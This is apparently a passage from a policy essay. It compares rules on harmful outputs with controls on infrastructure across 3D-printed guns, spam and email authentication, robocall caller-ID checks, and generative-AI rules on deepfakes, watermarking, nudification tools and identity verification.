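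Gun owners object to the goal as well as the method. John Commerford of the NRA called homemade firearms "a proud, time-honored American tradition", and the California Rifle & Pistol Association argued that criminals would buy their printers in another state while law-abiding hobbyists paid more. The Judiciary Committee's staff thought the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, posed little threat to AB 2047. They noted that the Supreme Court has accepted conditions on the commercial sale of guns and that the bill regulates only the sale of machines. Opponents could reply that rules for gun dealers do not restrict people who sell other products. In the New Jersey case, the trial court dismissed the Second Amendment claim because nobody alleged that the law had stopped them printing a gun. Someone whose printer blocked a gun from being printed could make that allegation.

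The out-of-state problem might be solved if manufacturers put blocking into every printer they sell. The Syracuse Law Review expects that California and New York together are large enough to make them do so. In June, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence's *20 Prosecutors from Across the U.S. Pen Letter to Major Companies* (2026) urged Bambu Lab, Creality and Flashforge to block gun designs voluntarily. By Everytown's count, 11 states generally prohibit 3D-printed guns and six more require serial numbers. In most of the other 33, an adult who may own a gun can lawfully print one, so a block built into every printer would override a choice that those states leave to their residents.

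Opponents of AB 2047 ranged from the ACLU and the Free Software Foundation to the NRA, a mix as odd as the one that defeated limits on encryption in the 1990s, but this time they lost the vote. One difference may be money. Software exporters led the earlier fight, whereas the large makers of industrial printers, such as Stratasys and 3D Systems, stayed quiet in this one, according to Stevenson, presumably because the June bill exempted their customers. The printing industry's trade association even supported the legislation, although its chairman, Bill Decker, told Lieb "it's not going to work" and called it more of a political statement. The August amendments removed the industrial exemption only weeks before the final votes. The large manufacturers can still influence the outcome, however, because California's ban cannot begin without a standard, and ASTM's standards are written by consensus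 among its members, who include companies from the industries concerned.

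## Spam: from penalties for senders to proof of who is sending

California's ban on unblocked printers cannot start until an industry body publishes a standard. The email industry wrote its own standards and enforced them against everyone who sends mail, though Congress never required it to. Congress passed an output rule on junk email in 2003, but mail providers were already filtering spam and sharing lists of known offenders, so the controls did not simply follow the law's failure.

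### What CAN-SPAM forbids and allows

Congress estimated that unsolicited advertising grew from 7% of email in 2001 to more than half in 2003. That December it passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which appears in the United States Code as *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing* (2022). The Act lets a company email any stranger until that person asks it to stop. The company may not disguise where a message came from or use a misleading subject line. It must identify advertisements as such, give a postal address, offer a working way to opt out and act on opt-out requests within ten business days. Offenders face extra liability for guessing addresses in bulk or sending unlawful mail through hijacked computers.

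Under the CAN-SPAM Act, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and internet providers can sue spammers, but recipients cannot. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per email, according to the FTC's guide for businesses. The Act also overrode state laws on commercial email, except rules against falsity and deception. California had just passed a ban on email advertising without the recipient's consent, due to start on 1 January 2004. CAN-SPAM took effect that day and replaced the ban with a weaker rule.

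Congress mostly left gatekeepers alone. A business that knowingly lets someone advertise it with forged mail can be liable, but its suppliers are not liable unless they own most of the business, or know about the forged mail and profit from it. The Act also did not affect mail providers' policies on which messages to refuse. Congress conceded in its findings that federal legislation alone could not solve the problem and that technical measures would also be needed.

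### Why the FTC advised against a do-not-email list

Congress also asked the FTC to plan a national do-not-email registry, modeled on the Do Not Call list. By the end of May 2004, people had registered over 61.5 million phone numbers on that list and reported only about 400,000 violations. The FTC advised against copying the list for email, in a report that all five commissioners voted to issue (FTC, 2004).

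The FTC's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004) gives two main reasons. One is that spammers could use the list to find working addresses. A spammer could guess a million addresses and submit them for checking, as an honest marketer would. If the registry returned 960,000, the spammer would know that the 40,000 removed were real. The FTC considered scrambling the addresses with a one-way function, but a spammer could scramble the guesses too and compare the results. Secret decoy addresses would reveal a leak only after it had happened. The director of a trade group for bulk mailers thought the problem had no technical solution, because "you have to tell me who not to mail it to".

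The other reason was that investigators could rarely find the senders. One large internet provider collected 45 million spam messages in 2003 and linked about 2.6 million of them to 271 parties. After about 12,100 hours of legal work, it had enough evidence to sue or warn 91 of those parties, an average of 133 hours each. Phone companies, by contrast, kept a billing record of the number each call came from.

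Two other designs would have kept individual addresses private, but outlaw spammers could still have ignored them. A list of whole domains (the part of an address after the @ sign) would mostly have repeated the no-spam policies that providers already had. Under the other design, marketers would have sent everything through a government-approved forwarding service. Several experts warned that one attack on such a service could stop email across the country. Edward Felten, a computer scientist advising the FTC, thought engineers could avoid that, but expected outlaw spammers to ignore the service anyway.

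The FTC concluded that "without effective authentication of email, any Registry is doomed to fail." It proposed a meeting of engineers and companies to speed up work on verifying senders. If the market did not settle on a standard, the FTC could appoint a committee to choose one and then make it compulsory, though enforcing it against everyone would require new legislation. The FTC would reconsider a registry only after a standard was in place.

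The FTC held the meeting that November but never imposed a standard. The possibility of a mandate probably hurried companies only a little, if at all. AOL, Microsoft and Yahoo were each backing a design before the FTC reported, and the most important piece came eight years later, when nobody expected a federal mandate.

### Why email did not check the sender

Engineers wrote the basic rules for sending email, known as SMTP, in the early 1980s for a network of a few hundred computers, mostly at universities, research laboratories and military sites. The people who ran these computers had little reason to lie to one another, and delivering a message mattered more than proving where it came from. Many mail servers passed on messages for strangers as a courtesy.

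In an SMTP exchange, the sending server introduces itself, gives a return address, names the recipient, transmits the message and ends the connection. Only the recipient's address has to be accurate. The "From:" line that a reader sees is part of the message, like the letterhead inside an envelope, and need not match the return address on the outside. The receiving server can usually see the numerical internet address of the machine that connected to it, but it has to accept everything else without proof.

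### One forged message and three checks

Since then, engineers have added three checks to email without replacing SMTP. In an invented example, a fraudster who owns the domain parcels.example wants Anna to believe a message comes from her bank, riverbank.example.

1. The fraudster's server connects to Anna's mail provider and gives a return address at parcels.example. The "From:" line inside the message reads security@riverbank.example.
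2. The provider runs the SPF check (Sender Policy Framework). A domain's owner publishes a list of machines that may send its mail, and the provider looks up the list for the return address. The fraudster wrote the list for parcels.example and put his own server on it, so the message passes.
3. The provider runs the DKIM check (DomainKeys Identified Mail). The fraudster's server has signed the message with a secret key, and the provider fetches the matching public key from parcels.example. The signature is valid, so the message passes again.
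4. The provider runs the DMARC check (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), which compares the domain in the "From:" line with the domains that passed. The line names riverbank.example, but only parcels.example has passed, so the message fails.
5. The provider looks up what the bank wants done with failures. A domain's owner can ask receivers to take no action, treat the message as suspicious or reject it. The bank has asked for rejection, so Anna never sees the message.

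SPF and DKIM alone would not have protected Anna, because neither checks the From line she reads. The result depends on whose name the fraudster uses.

| What the fraudster does | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the bank in the "From:" line and his own domain behind it | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Puts the bank in both the "From:" line and the return address | Fail | Fail, without the bank's key | Fail |
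| Registers riverbank-alerts.example and uses it throughout | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The last row shows the main weakness. The checks establish which domain a message came from, not whether its owner is honest, and a new domain costs a few dollars. Messages from a fraudster who breaks into a real account at the bank also pass. Still, a provider that knows which domain sent a message can keep a record of that domain's past mail and treat mail from new domains with suspicion. In 2004 the FTC predicted that verified domains would improve filters and make prosecutions easier.

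### From filters to rules for bulk senders

Email providers began with something close to a private rule on output. They banned unsolicited bulk mail and used software to find it. Filters looked at volume and then at content. Some used customers' complaints to estimate how strongly each word suggested spam. If "mortgage" appears in 20% of spam and 1% of wanted mail, finding it in a message multiplies the odds that the message is spam by 20. Such filters make mistakes. Assurance Systems, an anti-spam company, tracked more than 9,000 mailings and found that providers blocked or filtered out 17% of the bulk email that people had agreed to receive.

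From 1997 operators also shared blocklists of machines that sent spam or relayed it for strangers. Operators closed many of these open relays, so spammers moved to badly configured proxy servers, which hide where traffic starts, and then to home computers they had infected with viruses. By 2004, according to a Microsoft manager, infected home computers sent between 15% and 60% of spam. Mises's argument about milk would predict this displacement, and providers responded much as he would have expected, by extending their controls to what spammers used next.

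That control was port blocking. Mail servers exchange messages through a numbered channel, port 25, which ordinary households don't need to use directly. Many internet providers blocked it for home customers and had them send mail through the provider's own server, usually with a password. This made it harder for infected computers to deliver spam directly to strangers' mail servers. The rule applied to all home customers of these providers, including the few who ran their own mail servers.

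The identity checks arrived slowly. Engineers published SPF as an experimental standard in 2006 and DKIM in 2007, and a group of companies including Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and PayPal announced DMARC in 2012. All three were voluntary, and a provider that refused every unverified message would have lost a lot of wanted mail.

Google and Yahoo changed that together in October 2023, when they announced rules that would take effect the following February. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require SPF or DKIM from everyone who writes to Gmail users, and SPF, DKIM and DMARC from bulk senders. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* sets the bulk threshold at 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts. Marketers must also let people unsubscribe with one click. This is stricter than CAN-SPAM, which lets a sender require a reply or a visit to a web page to opt out, and Google can enforce its rule without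 finding or suing anyone.

At first, Google mostly slowed down mail that broke the rules. For example, it sends bulk senders an error message when it limits the rate of their mail because the "From:" line does not match a verified domain. Microsoft began rejecting non-compliant bulk mail in May 2025, according to *Best Practices*, a guide for email senders. That November, Google stepped up enforcement, with permanent rejections as well as temporary ones. But bulk senders can still meet the DMARC requirement while asking receivers to take no action on mail that fails the check, so a shop can show that its own mail is genuine without asking anyone to stop forgeries.

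### What this cost small mail operators

Small providers told the FTC in 2004 that supporting several competing standards could be too expensive. A Comcast engineer thought it might take two years or more for any of them to be solid enough for smaller systems. The software is now free, and a competent administrator can set up all three checks in an afternoon. The harder problems come from other operators' decisions, which a small operator has no ordinary way to appeal. A blocklist may cover a whole range of internet addresses because of one bad customer, and the operator of a small server in that range then has to persuade a company it has no contract with to lift the block.

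Some rules are also harder for small senders to meet. Google advises senders to keep complaints below 0.1% of their messages. A shop that sends 5,000 messages a day can get four complaints and stay below that rate. If a village choir sends its newsletter to 300 Gmail users and one of them clicks "spam" by mistake, the rate for that day is 0.33%.

The clearest harm was to mailing lists. A list forwards each member's message to the others from a server that is not in the SPF record for the member's domain. If the list adds a footer, the DKIM signature no longer matches either. In April 2014, to stop a wave of forgeries, Yahoo and AOL began asking receivers to reject any message from their users' addresses that failed DMARC. Other providers then bounced ordinary list messages from Yahoo and AOL users, and some list software removed the subscribers whose providers had bounced the messages. Volunteers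 who ran lists had to rewrite members' "From:" lines to get their mail delivered.

Nobody has a good count of how many small operators gave up and moved to a large provider. Security updates, storage and the convenience of Gmail would have pushed many of them to move anyway. But these rules came from companies that compete with small operators for customers, and no legislature weighed the burden on those operators, whereas the committees in Sacramento at least tried to weigh the burden on printer owners.

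### Charging for each message

Many people thought a better solution was to charge for sending email. At a tenth of a cent per message, a spammer would pay $10,000 to send 10 million messages. If one recipient in 100,000 bought something and each sale made $50 before the email charge, the spammer would lose $5,000 and stop. Someone who sent 30 messages a day would pay about $11 a year.

The FTC agreed that the low cost of sending was a root cause of spam, but it did not propose a charge. Nobody had settled who would pay, who would receive the money, how much it should be or how to collect it, and a charge would need deeper changes to email than sender checks. Owners of infected computers would also be billed for the spam their machines sent. A postage system would therefore have needed a reliable way to identify senders first.

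In 1992, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring senders to do computational work instead of paying money, and in 1997 Adam Back released a working version called Hashcash. The sender's computer tries different numbers until a scrambling function, applied to the number and the recipient's address, gives a result that starts with 20 zeros in binary. This takes about a million attempts on average, while the recipient can check the answer in one.

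Proof-of-work favored spammers because they had more computers than honest bulk senders did. Suppose each message takes 20 seconds of computation. A charity with 100,000 subscribers would need 23 days on one machine to send a newsletter. A spammer with 10,000 infected computers could send 43 million messages a day and pay nothing for the electricity. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton found no amount of work per message that would stop spammers without also stopping many legitimate senders.

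AOL tried a limited form of postage in 2006 with Goodmail, a company that charged bulk senders up to about a cent a message for assured delivery. EFF and other groups protested that mail from people who didn't pay would get worse treatment. Goodmail closed in 2011.

Postage was also harder to introduce gradually than sender checks. A provider that demanded payment before most senders could pay would have lost its customers' mail. A provider that checked SPF in 2006 could still accept mail from senders that had published no list, and the check was useful whenever a sender had published one. Each domain could join when it liked, until enough had joined for Google to require it.

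### Robocalls, where Congress required the checks

In 2004 the FTC wrote that only the most sophisticated telemarketers could fake a caller ID without help from their phone company. Internet calling soon made this easy and cheap, so callers, like email senders, could readily fake their identity. Rules on the calls themselves already existed, including the Do Not Call list and limits on recorded calls, but the FCC's fines for breaking them mostly went uncollected.

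The TRACED Act's remedy was authenticated caller ID, due on the internet-based parts of phone networks by 30 June 2021. Under this system, called STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's phone company attaches a signed statement to each call, and the company that delivers the call checks the signature. The statement has one of three grades. The top grade means that the caller's company knows the customer and knows that the customer has the right to use the number. The middle grade means that it knows only the customer, and the lowest means that it knows only where the call entered its network.

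A domain's owner controls its DKIM key, but a phone company signs calls for its customers, so the signature's reliability depends on how well the company knows the customer. The FCC found that Lingo Telecom, which carried the fake Biden calls in 2024, had put incorrect grades on spoofed calls because it had not checked its customer properly. Signatures also get lost when a call crosses older equipment.

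Since then the FCC has extended the control several times to address gaps. According to its *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), the FCC set up a public register in 2021 for the phone companies where calls begin and end, then added the gateways that bring in foreign calls, and then every company in between. A phone company may accept calls directly only from companies on the register, which has over 11,000 filings. In July 2026 the FCC proposed stricter filing rules because dishonest companies were getting onto the register, or back onto it after removal.

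In October 2025 the FCC made proposals on verified caller identity and on labelling calls from abroad, to show people who is calling (Christensen 2026, *Beyond the Banners*). Phone companies already have to know their customers, but the FCC had never told them how. In its *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), adopted in April, the FCC asked for comment on making them collect a name, physical address, government identification number and second phone number before giving anyone service. High-volume callers would also have to state what the calls are for. Companies would keep the records for four years after a customer left.

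The FCC also proposed a base penalty of $2,500 for each illegal call that a company lets through by failing in this duty. A company that let one customer make 10,000 such calls would face a $25 million penalty. Many small internet phone companies could not pay that, so the penalty would probably mainly deter companies with more to lose.

The FCC took its model from banks, which must verify customers to prevent money laundering. But a phone is often a poor person's first account, and people can buy prepaid service with little identification. The FCC asked how to avoid hindering affordable service for millions of Americans, how to protect the records from theft and whether small companies need lighter requirements. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Weighs Efforts to Address Robocalls as Industry Pushes Back* (2026) reports that phone companies urged caution and that the earlier measures had reduced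 some forms of spoofing. One trade group asked the FCC to let companies rely on identity checks that others had already done. The FCC declined for the time being because it feared a loophole.

Kraakman's condition about gatekeepers' own reasons to prevent a wrong may explain why Congress had to act on calls but not on email. Gmail pays to store and filter spam and loses users if it filters badly, whereas a phone company earns money from the calls it carries. Phone companies also had a long-standing duty to connect calls and needed the FCC's permission to block suspicious ones, while Google could refuse mail without anyone's permission.

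The FCC's latest steps go beyond fraud. In November 2026 it adopted rules requiring internet phone companies to make new national-security certifications before getting direct access to American numbers (Telecompaper, *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*). It also voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from such access (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). The April proposal had already asked whether customer records collected to stop robocalls could help investigators with drug dealing, human trafficking, espionage and foreign influence campaigns.

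## Generative AI: from rules on images and text to rules on tools and providers

Congress banned deceptive junk email twenty years before Google made bulk senders prove who they were. With generative AI, lawmakers have written rules on harmful images and rules on the tools that make them within a year or two of each other, sometimes starting with the tools. The order of events is therefore weak evidence of whether one kind of rule led to the other, and the reasons that officials and companies gave at the time matter more.

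### Rules on sexual deepfakes

A *deepfake* is a realistic image, video or recording of a real person made or altered with AI. The main American law on sexual deepfakes is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. Its criminal ban on posting intimate images of someone without consent, whether real or fake, took effect at once. Its rules for platforms have applied since 19 May 2026, when the FTC (2026) began to enforce them. A platform must offer a way to report such images and must remove them, along with known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request.

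This duty falls on platforms, but only for images that somebody has reported, so it is still close to an output rule. The victim has to find the image first, and a cropped copy may not count as identical. In the week the duty began, the FTC warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. It accused them of having no process for removal requests, which could cost them up to $53,088 per violation. Congress had not banned the tools themselves, so a nudify site that added a working complaint form could apparently satisfy the removal duty and go on making the images.

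Before enforcement began, experts told CyberScoop they had questions about the FTC's resources and priorities. In September, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), the agency asked victims to report platforms that miss the deadline.

Britain already punished people for sharing such images, and since 6 February 2026 it has also been a crime there to create or request one. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make sharing them a crime.

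### Rules on labels

Labelling rules are meant to stop people from being fooled. They require the maker of an AI system to mark what it produces, and some also require platforms to read the marks.

| | Duty on the maker of the AI system | Duty on others | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Mark audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way | Professional users must disclose deepfakes | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
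| China | Add visible labels, and hidden labels in the file's data | Platforms must check uploads for labels, and app stores must ask AI apps about theirs | 1 September 2025 |
| California | Put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, and offer a free detection tool | Large platforms must show origin data from 2027, and camera makers must offer it from 2028 | 2 August 2026 |

According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the EU fine for unmarked output can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the marks need to be robust only as far as is "technically feasible". California's duty on AI makers covers only systems with more than a million monthly users. China lets a provider leave off the visible label at a user's request, if it records who asked and keeps that record for at least six months.

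### How a watermark works

Some labels are metadata attached to a file, so they are lost when someone takes a screenshot. A watermark is part of the content itself. The best-known method for watermarking text comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland.

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, choosing among several likely candidates. Before each choice, the watermarking program uses the previous word and a secret key to sort the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half, then nudges the model towards green words. Readers notice nothing because the halves change at every word. Someone with the key can redo the sorting and count the green words.

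In a 200-word text, a person who doesn't know the lists will use about 100 green words, give or take 7. If the watermarked model picks green words 70% of the time, its text will have about 140. The chance that an unwatermarked text has at least that many is around one in 130 million.

Editing weakens the signal quickly, because changing one word also changes the lists for the next word. If an editor replaces a quarter of the words at random, a word and the one before it both survive only 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75). The other positions go back to being green half the time.

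| Words replaced | Expected green words out of 200 | Chance that unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 1 in 130 million |
| A quarter | about 123 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Half | 110 | 1 in 11 |

A teacher could reasonably act on the first result. With the second, a school would expect to wrongly accuse one pupil for every 1,400 honest essays it checked. The last result is useless, and the same problem affects short texts and texts that leave the model little choice of words, such as a list of capital cities.

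Images offer far more room for a hidden mark. One of the oldest methods uses a secret key to pick 10,000 pairs of pixels, then makes the first pixel of each pair brighter and the second darker by one step out of 256. In an ordinary photo, the differences within pairs are typically around 20 steps, but they average zero, give or take 0.2. In the marked photo they average 2, ten times that margin. Newer systems such as Google's SynthID train a neural network to hide and find a pattern that can survive cropping and compression.

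### How well the marks survive

Text watermarks work poorly when someone rewrites the text. Xia Han and colleagues tested Google's text version of SynthID in 2025 and found that paraphrasing, pasting marked passages into other text, and translating into another language and back all made the mark much harder to detect. None of these methods takes any skill, and a student who asks a second chatbot to reword an essay may weaken the watermark without meaning to hide anything.

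Image marks survive ordinary edits better but are vulnerable to deliberate removal. In 2025, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo published UnMarker, an attack that requires no knowledge of how a mark works. After the attack, even the most robust scheme they tested was detectable in only 43% of images. The winners of a removal contest reported the same year that they had removed the marks from 95.7% of images with little visible damage.

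Origin data attached to a file often fails to reach viewers even when nobody tries to remove it. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video carrying the industry's standard origin data to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. Because the platforms were at fault, the result supports imposing duties on distributors, such as China's and California's.

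In February 2026 Microsoft researchers modelled 60 combinations of signed notes, watermarks and fingerprints, and found some so unreliable that they could confuse people more than help them. They also described an attack in which someone uses AI to change a few pixels of a genuine news photo so that platforms label it as AI-altered.

### Why open-weight models weaken duties on the maker

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a mark or refuse a request before anything reaches the user. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run or alter the model. The green-word nudge is a step in the program that runs the model, not part of the parameters, so the user can leave it out. When Stability AI published its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, users could turn off the watermark by disabling one line of code.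 Researchers have tried training the mark into the parameters instead, but Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich found in 2025 that ordinary further training wore it away.

The same freedom lets people teach a model new subjects. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable add-ons for making images of particular real people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96% of the add-ons depicted women. Making an add-on takes about 20 photos and a home computer.

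Lawmakers have mostly responded by holding whoever alters the model responsible. In California, if a company licenses a system and removes its ability to add marks, the maker must revoke the licence within 96 hours. This may work against businesses, but it will have little effect on anonymous hobbyists.

### Grok and the gaps it exposed

The largest scandal so far involved a chatbot hosted by its developer, not an open-weight model. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, runs on the company's servers and answers posts on his social network, X. In late December 2025, X users began replying to strangers' photos and asking Grok to undress the people in them, which it did in public. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January and found that over half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", Computer Weekly reported. *Grok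 is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that Grok's images included at least 23,000 of children, a figure that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample.

Some of the responses dealt with the images people made and would not restrict image generators. Musk said that people who used Grok to make illegal images would "suffer consequences". Police arrested several users, in some cases after reports from X, and xAI sued one user while victims were suing xAI, according to Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn (2026). In January the US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people who make or share sexual deepfakes of them. In June a Senate committee approved another reporting and removal scheme, after a few senators raised free-speech concerns (Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System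 Clears Senate Panel*).

Other governments acted against the service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a time. In Britain, the regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and X soon said it had taken measures against such images. But in February Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate xAI for illegal images that people made in the separate Grok app. The Online Safety Act covers what users share with one another and mostly leaves out what a chatbot makes for one person in private.

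British ministers gave two reasons for going further. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, argued that "the responsibilities do not just lie with individuals for their own behaviour" (PoliticsHome, *Ofcom launches formal investigation*). The prime minister promised in February to bring every AI chatbot under the illegal-content duties, and presented this as closing a loophole, according to *X marks the spot* by the law firm Macfarlanes. Neither complained that an existing rule on images had gone unenforced, and the offence of creating such images had begun only that month.

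The government had also announced a ban on nudification tools in December, before the scandal broke. The proposed ban covered only tools with no other purpose, so it would not cover Grok. Burton reports in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes* that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, criticised this limit. By October police had Home Office guidance on the new offences, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

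Britain's next proposal, which ministers announced in September, is a law to make technology companies stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images on their devices and platforms. *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026), from the culture department (DCMS), gives the aim as tackling abuse "before harm occurs". Phone software that recognises nudity raises some of the same questions as client-side scanning, even if it reports nothing to anyone.

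In October, Ofcom began deciding whether X had broken the law. Reuters had found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

### The EU ban on nudification tools

The EU went further than Britain's original plan. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, had no ban on such tools. The member states' governments and Parliament added one in March 2026, two months after the Grok scandal, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

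The rule covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. Providers break it if they sell a system meant to make such images, or if they sell, without reasonable safeguards, a general system that will foreseeably and repeatedly produce them. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) suggests safeguards such as cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, and filtering what it produces.

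The part about purpose-built tools is nearly an output rule, like California's rule on mills sold for making guns. The safeguard duty is an infrastructure control, because it affects every image generator on the European market, including those whose customers only want harmless images. Lawmakers tried to limit the side effects. Medical images, clothes try-on apps and cartoonish nudes stay lawful. A provider is not in breach if users can get round its safeguards only by substantially modifying the system. What counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on whether the developer released the model openly.

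People who use AI systems break the ban only if they intend to make the forbidden material. The AI Act's definition of a "deployer" also excludes people acting for private reasons. The ban therefore does not cover a teenager who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photo, though national criminal law may.

The lawmakers justified the ban by the scale of the abuse. They wrote that the spread of such apps had "created an urgent need for an explicit regulatory prohibition" and that providers needed clarity about their duties. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, came closer to saying that output rules were inadequate. She said in the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* that removing content after the harm is done, or being open about it, is "not nearly enough". Her objection was that such rules act too late, even if everyone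 obeys them.

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), campaigners at AlgorithmWatch, gave a third reason in *Addition to the AI Act*, which was that existing law has gaps. They argued that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, mainly governs how such images spread, while national criminal laws vary. They also wanted liability to fall on whoever strips the safeguards from an open model, not on its original developer.

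Vergnolle, a legal scholar, doubts that Europe needed a new rule because, on her account, the old one had barely been tried. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risks of its service, yet none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". The amendment does not remove her worry, because when an AI system is built into a very large platform, regulators are to start from the same risk assessment. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can still run its own investigation afterwards.

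In the United States, Minnesota has passed its own ban on nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Masnick (2026), though no admirer of Musk, thinks the suit is a good one and the law is far too broad. If he is right, American courts may push states back towards rules on the images.

### App stores, model hosts and payment firms

On the day the ban began, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps, because app stores are often the main way people get them. Even a banned app has to reach users somehow, and only two stores serve most phones. In January the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, had found 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, although both companies had rules against them. The same month three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their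 stores, arguing that the apps broke the stores' own terms. The senators were appealing to a private output rule that nobody was enforcing, which fits the pattern of escalation fairly well.

Payment firms can cut off sellers of deepfake tools without a statute, and in August 2025, 47 American attorneys general urged them to do so. In Britain, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms and internet providers to withdraw their services from a site, but it has said that the law sets a high bar for blocking.

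The clearest test came in May 2025, when Civitai, the main site for the add-ons that the Oxford researchers counted, banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. By July, users had moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, a much larger host, according to the news site 404 Media. The ban probably made the models harder for casual users to find, but it did not get rid of them, and the files were small enough to keep on a home computer.

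### Identity checks and proof of personhood

In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring some business customers to show a government-issued identity document before using its most advanced models through its developer service. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. The company said it added the check because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies. This is one of the clearest cases in AI of escalation from a rule on outputs to a check on identity.

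In February 2026 OpenAI added a program that gives verified security professionals fuller access to its models' hacking capabilities. OpenAI said it did this because the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. Even a good filter cannot tell them apart if it reads only the request.

Since January 2023, China's rules on synthetic media have required providers to verify users' real identities, for example by phone number or identity card. This requirement was not a response to failed labelling rules, because it took effect together with the first labelling duties and real-name registration was already normal on the Chinese internet.

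*Proof of personhood* would apply to the whole internet. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Steven Adler and colleagues from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities proposed that a trusted body check each person once and issue one digital credential. A website could then confirm, without learning the person's name, that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account there. Two websites could not tell that they had the same visitor. The paper argues that existing defences are weak because AI can increasingly solve tests such as puzzles that ask users to pick out traffic lights.

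People could still sell or lend their credentials, and an AI agent could act under a borrowed one. Whoever issues the credentials also gains the power to shut people out. No government has made such a credential compulsory for going online, but private schemes exist. World, a company that Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises to issue its credential. In 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting the scans.

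### Signing real photographs

If marks on AI images are easy to remove, another option is to mark real photos. A camera with a secret key in its hardware can sign each photo as it is taken, much as a mail server signs a message with DKIM, and anyone can then check whether the file has been altered. Leica sold the first such camera in 2023, and Google's Pixel 10 phones have signed photos since 2025.

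Google's engineers wrote that AI labels are weak because when platforms label only some AI images, people wrongly take the unlabelled ones to be real. From 2028, California will require camera and phone makers to give owners the option of signing their photos. The burden on owners is light, but an unsigned photo could come to look suspicious, and most cameras in use can't sign photos.

A valid signature also doesn't guarantee that the camera took the image or that the image shows a real scene. In September 2025 Nikon had to cancel the certificates behind its signing service after a photographer used the Z6III's multiple-exposure function to make the camera sign an image it had not taken. Even a camera without such flaws will sign a photo of a screen.

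### Regulating use instead of models

Some researchers think lawmakers should punish harmful uses and leave the models alone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that a model often lacks the information to distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one. A phishing email can read exactly like an honest marketing email, and the harm lies in the link or attachment, which the model is not given. A model that refused to write one would have to refuse the other. The recipient's mail provider can see the link and the sender's record, so it is better able to act.

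The argument is weaker for nudification, because a request to undress a stranger in a photo has few innocent explanations. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) found too little evidence in most areas to show that open models make misuse worse, but judged that they considerably increase the risk of fake intimate images.

Supporters of regulating models reply that a rule on use takes effect only after the harm is done. A court can make a fraudster repay the money, but it cannot make pupils forget a picture that went around their school. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) likewise notes that a developer who publishes a model's parameters cannot take them back. If a model gave someone real help with a biological weapon, punishing that person afterwards would do little to repair the harm.

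I think both sides are right about different tools. The reply that the harm is permanent gives a reason to act early, but it does not show that an early control will reach the people who cause the harm. The EU can make xAI put filters on Grok because xAI runs Grok. It has no such power over someone who downloaded an image model in 2023 and keeps it on a laptop, and for that person the criminal law on images is still the only rule with any effect. A control can still come in time for models that nobody has published yet, which is partly why some governments have turned to chips, cloud access and the release of new models.

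## What measurements show about output rules and infrastructure controls

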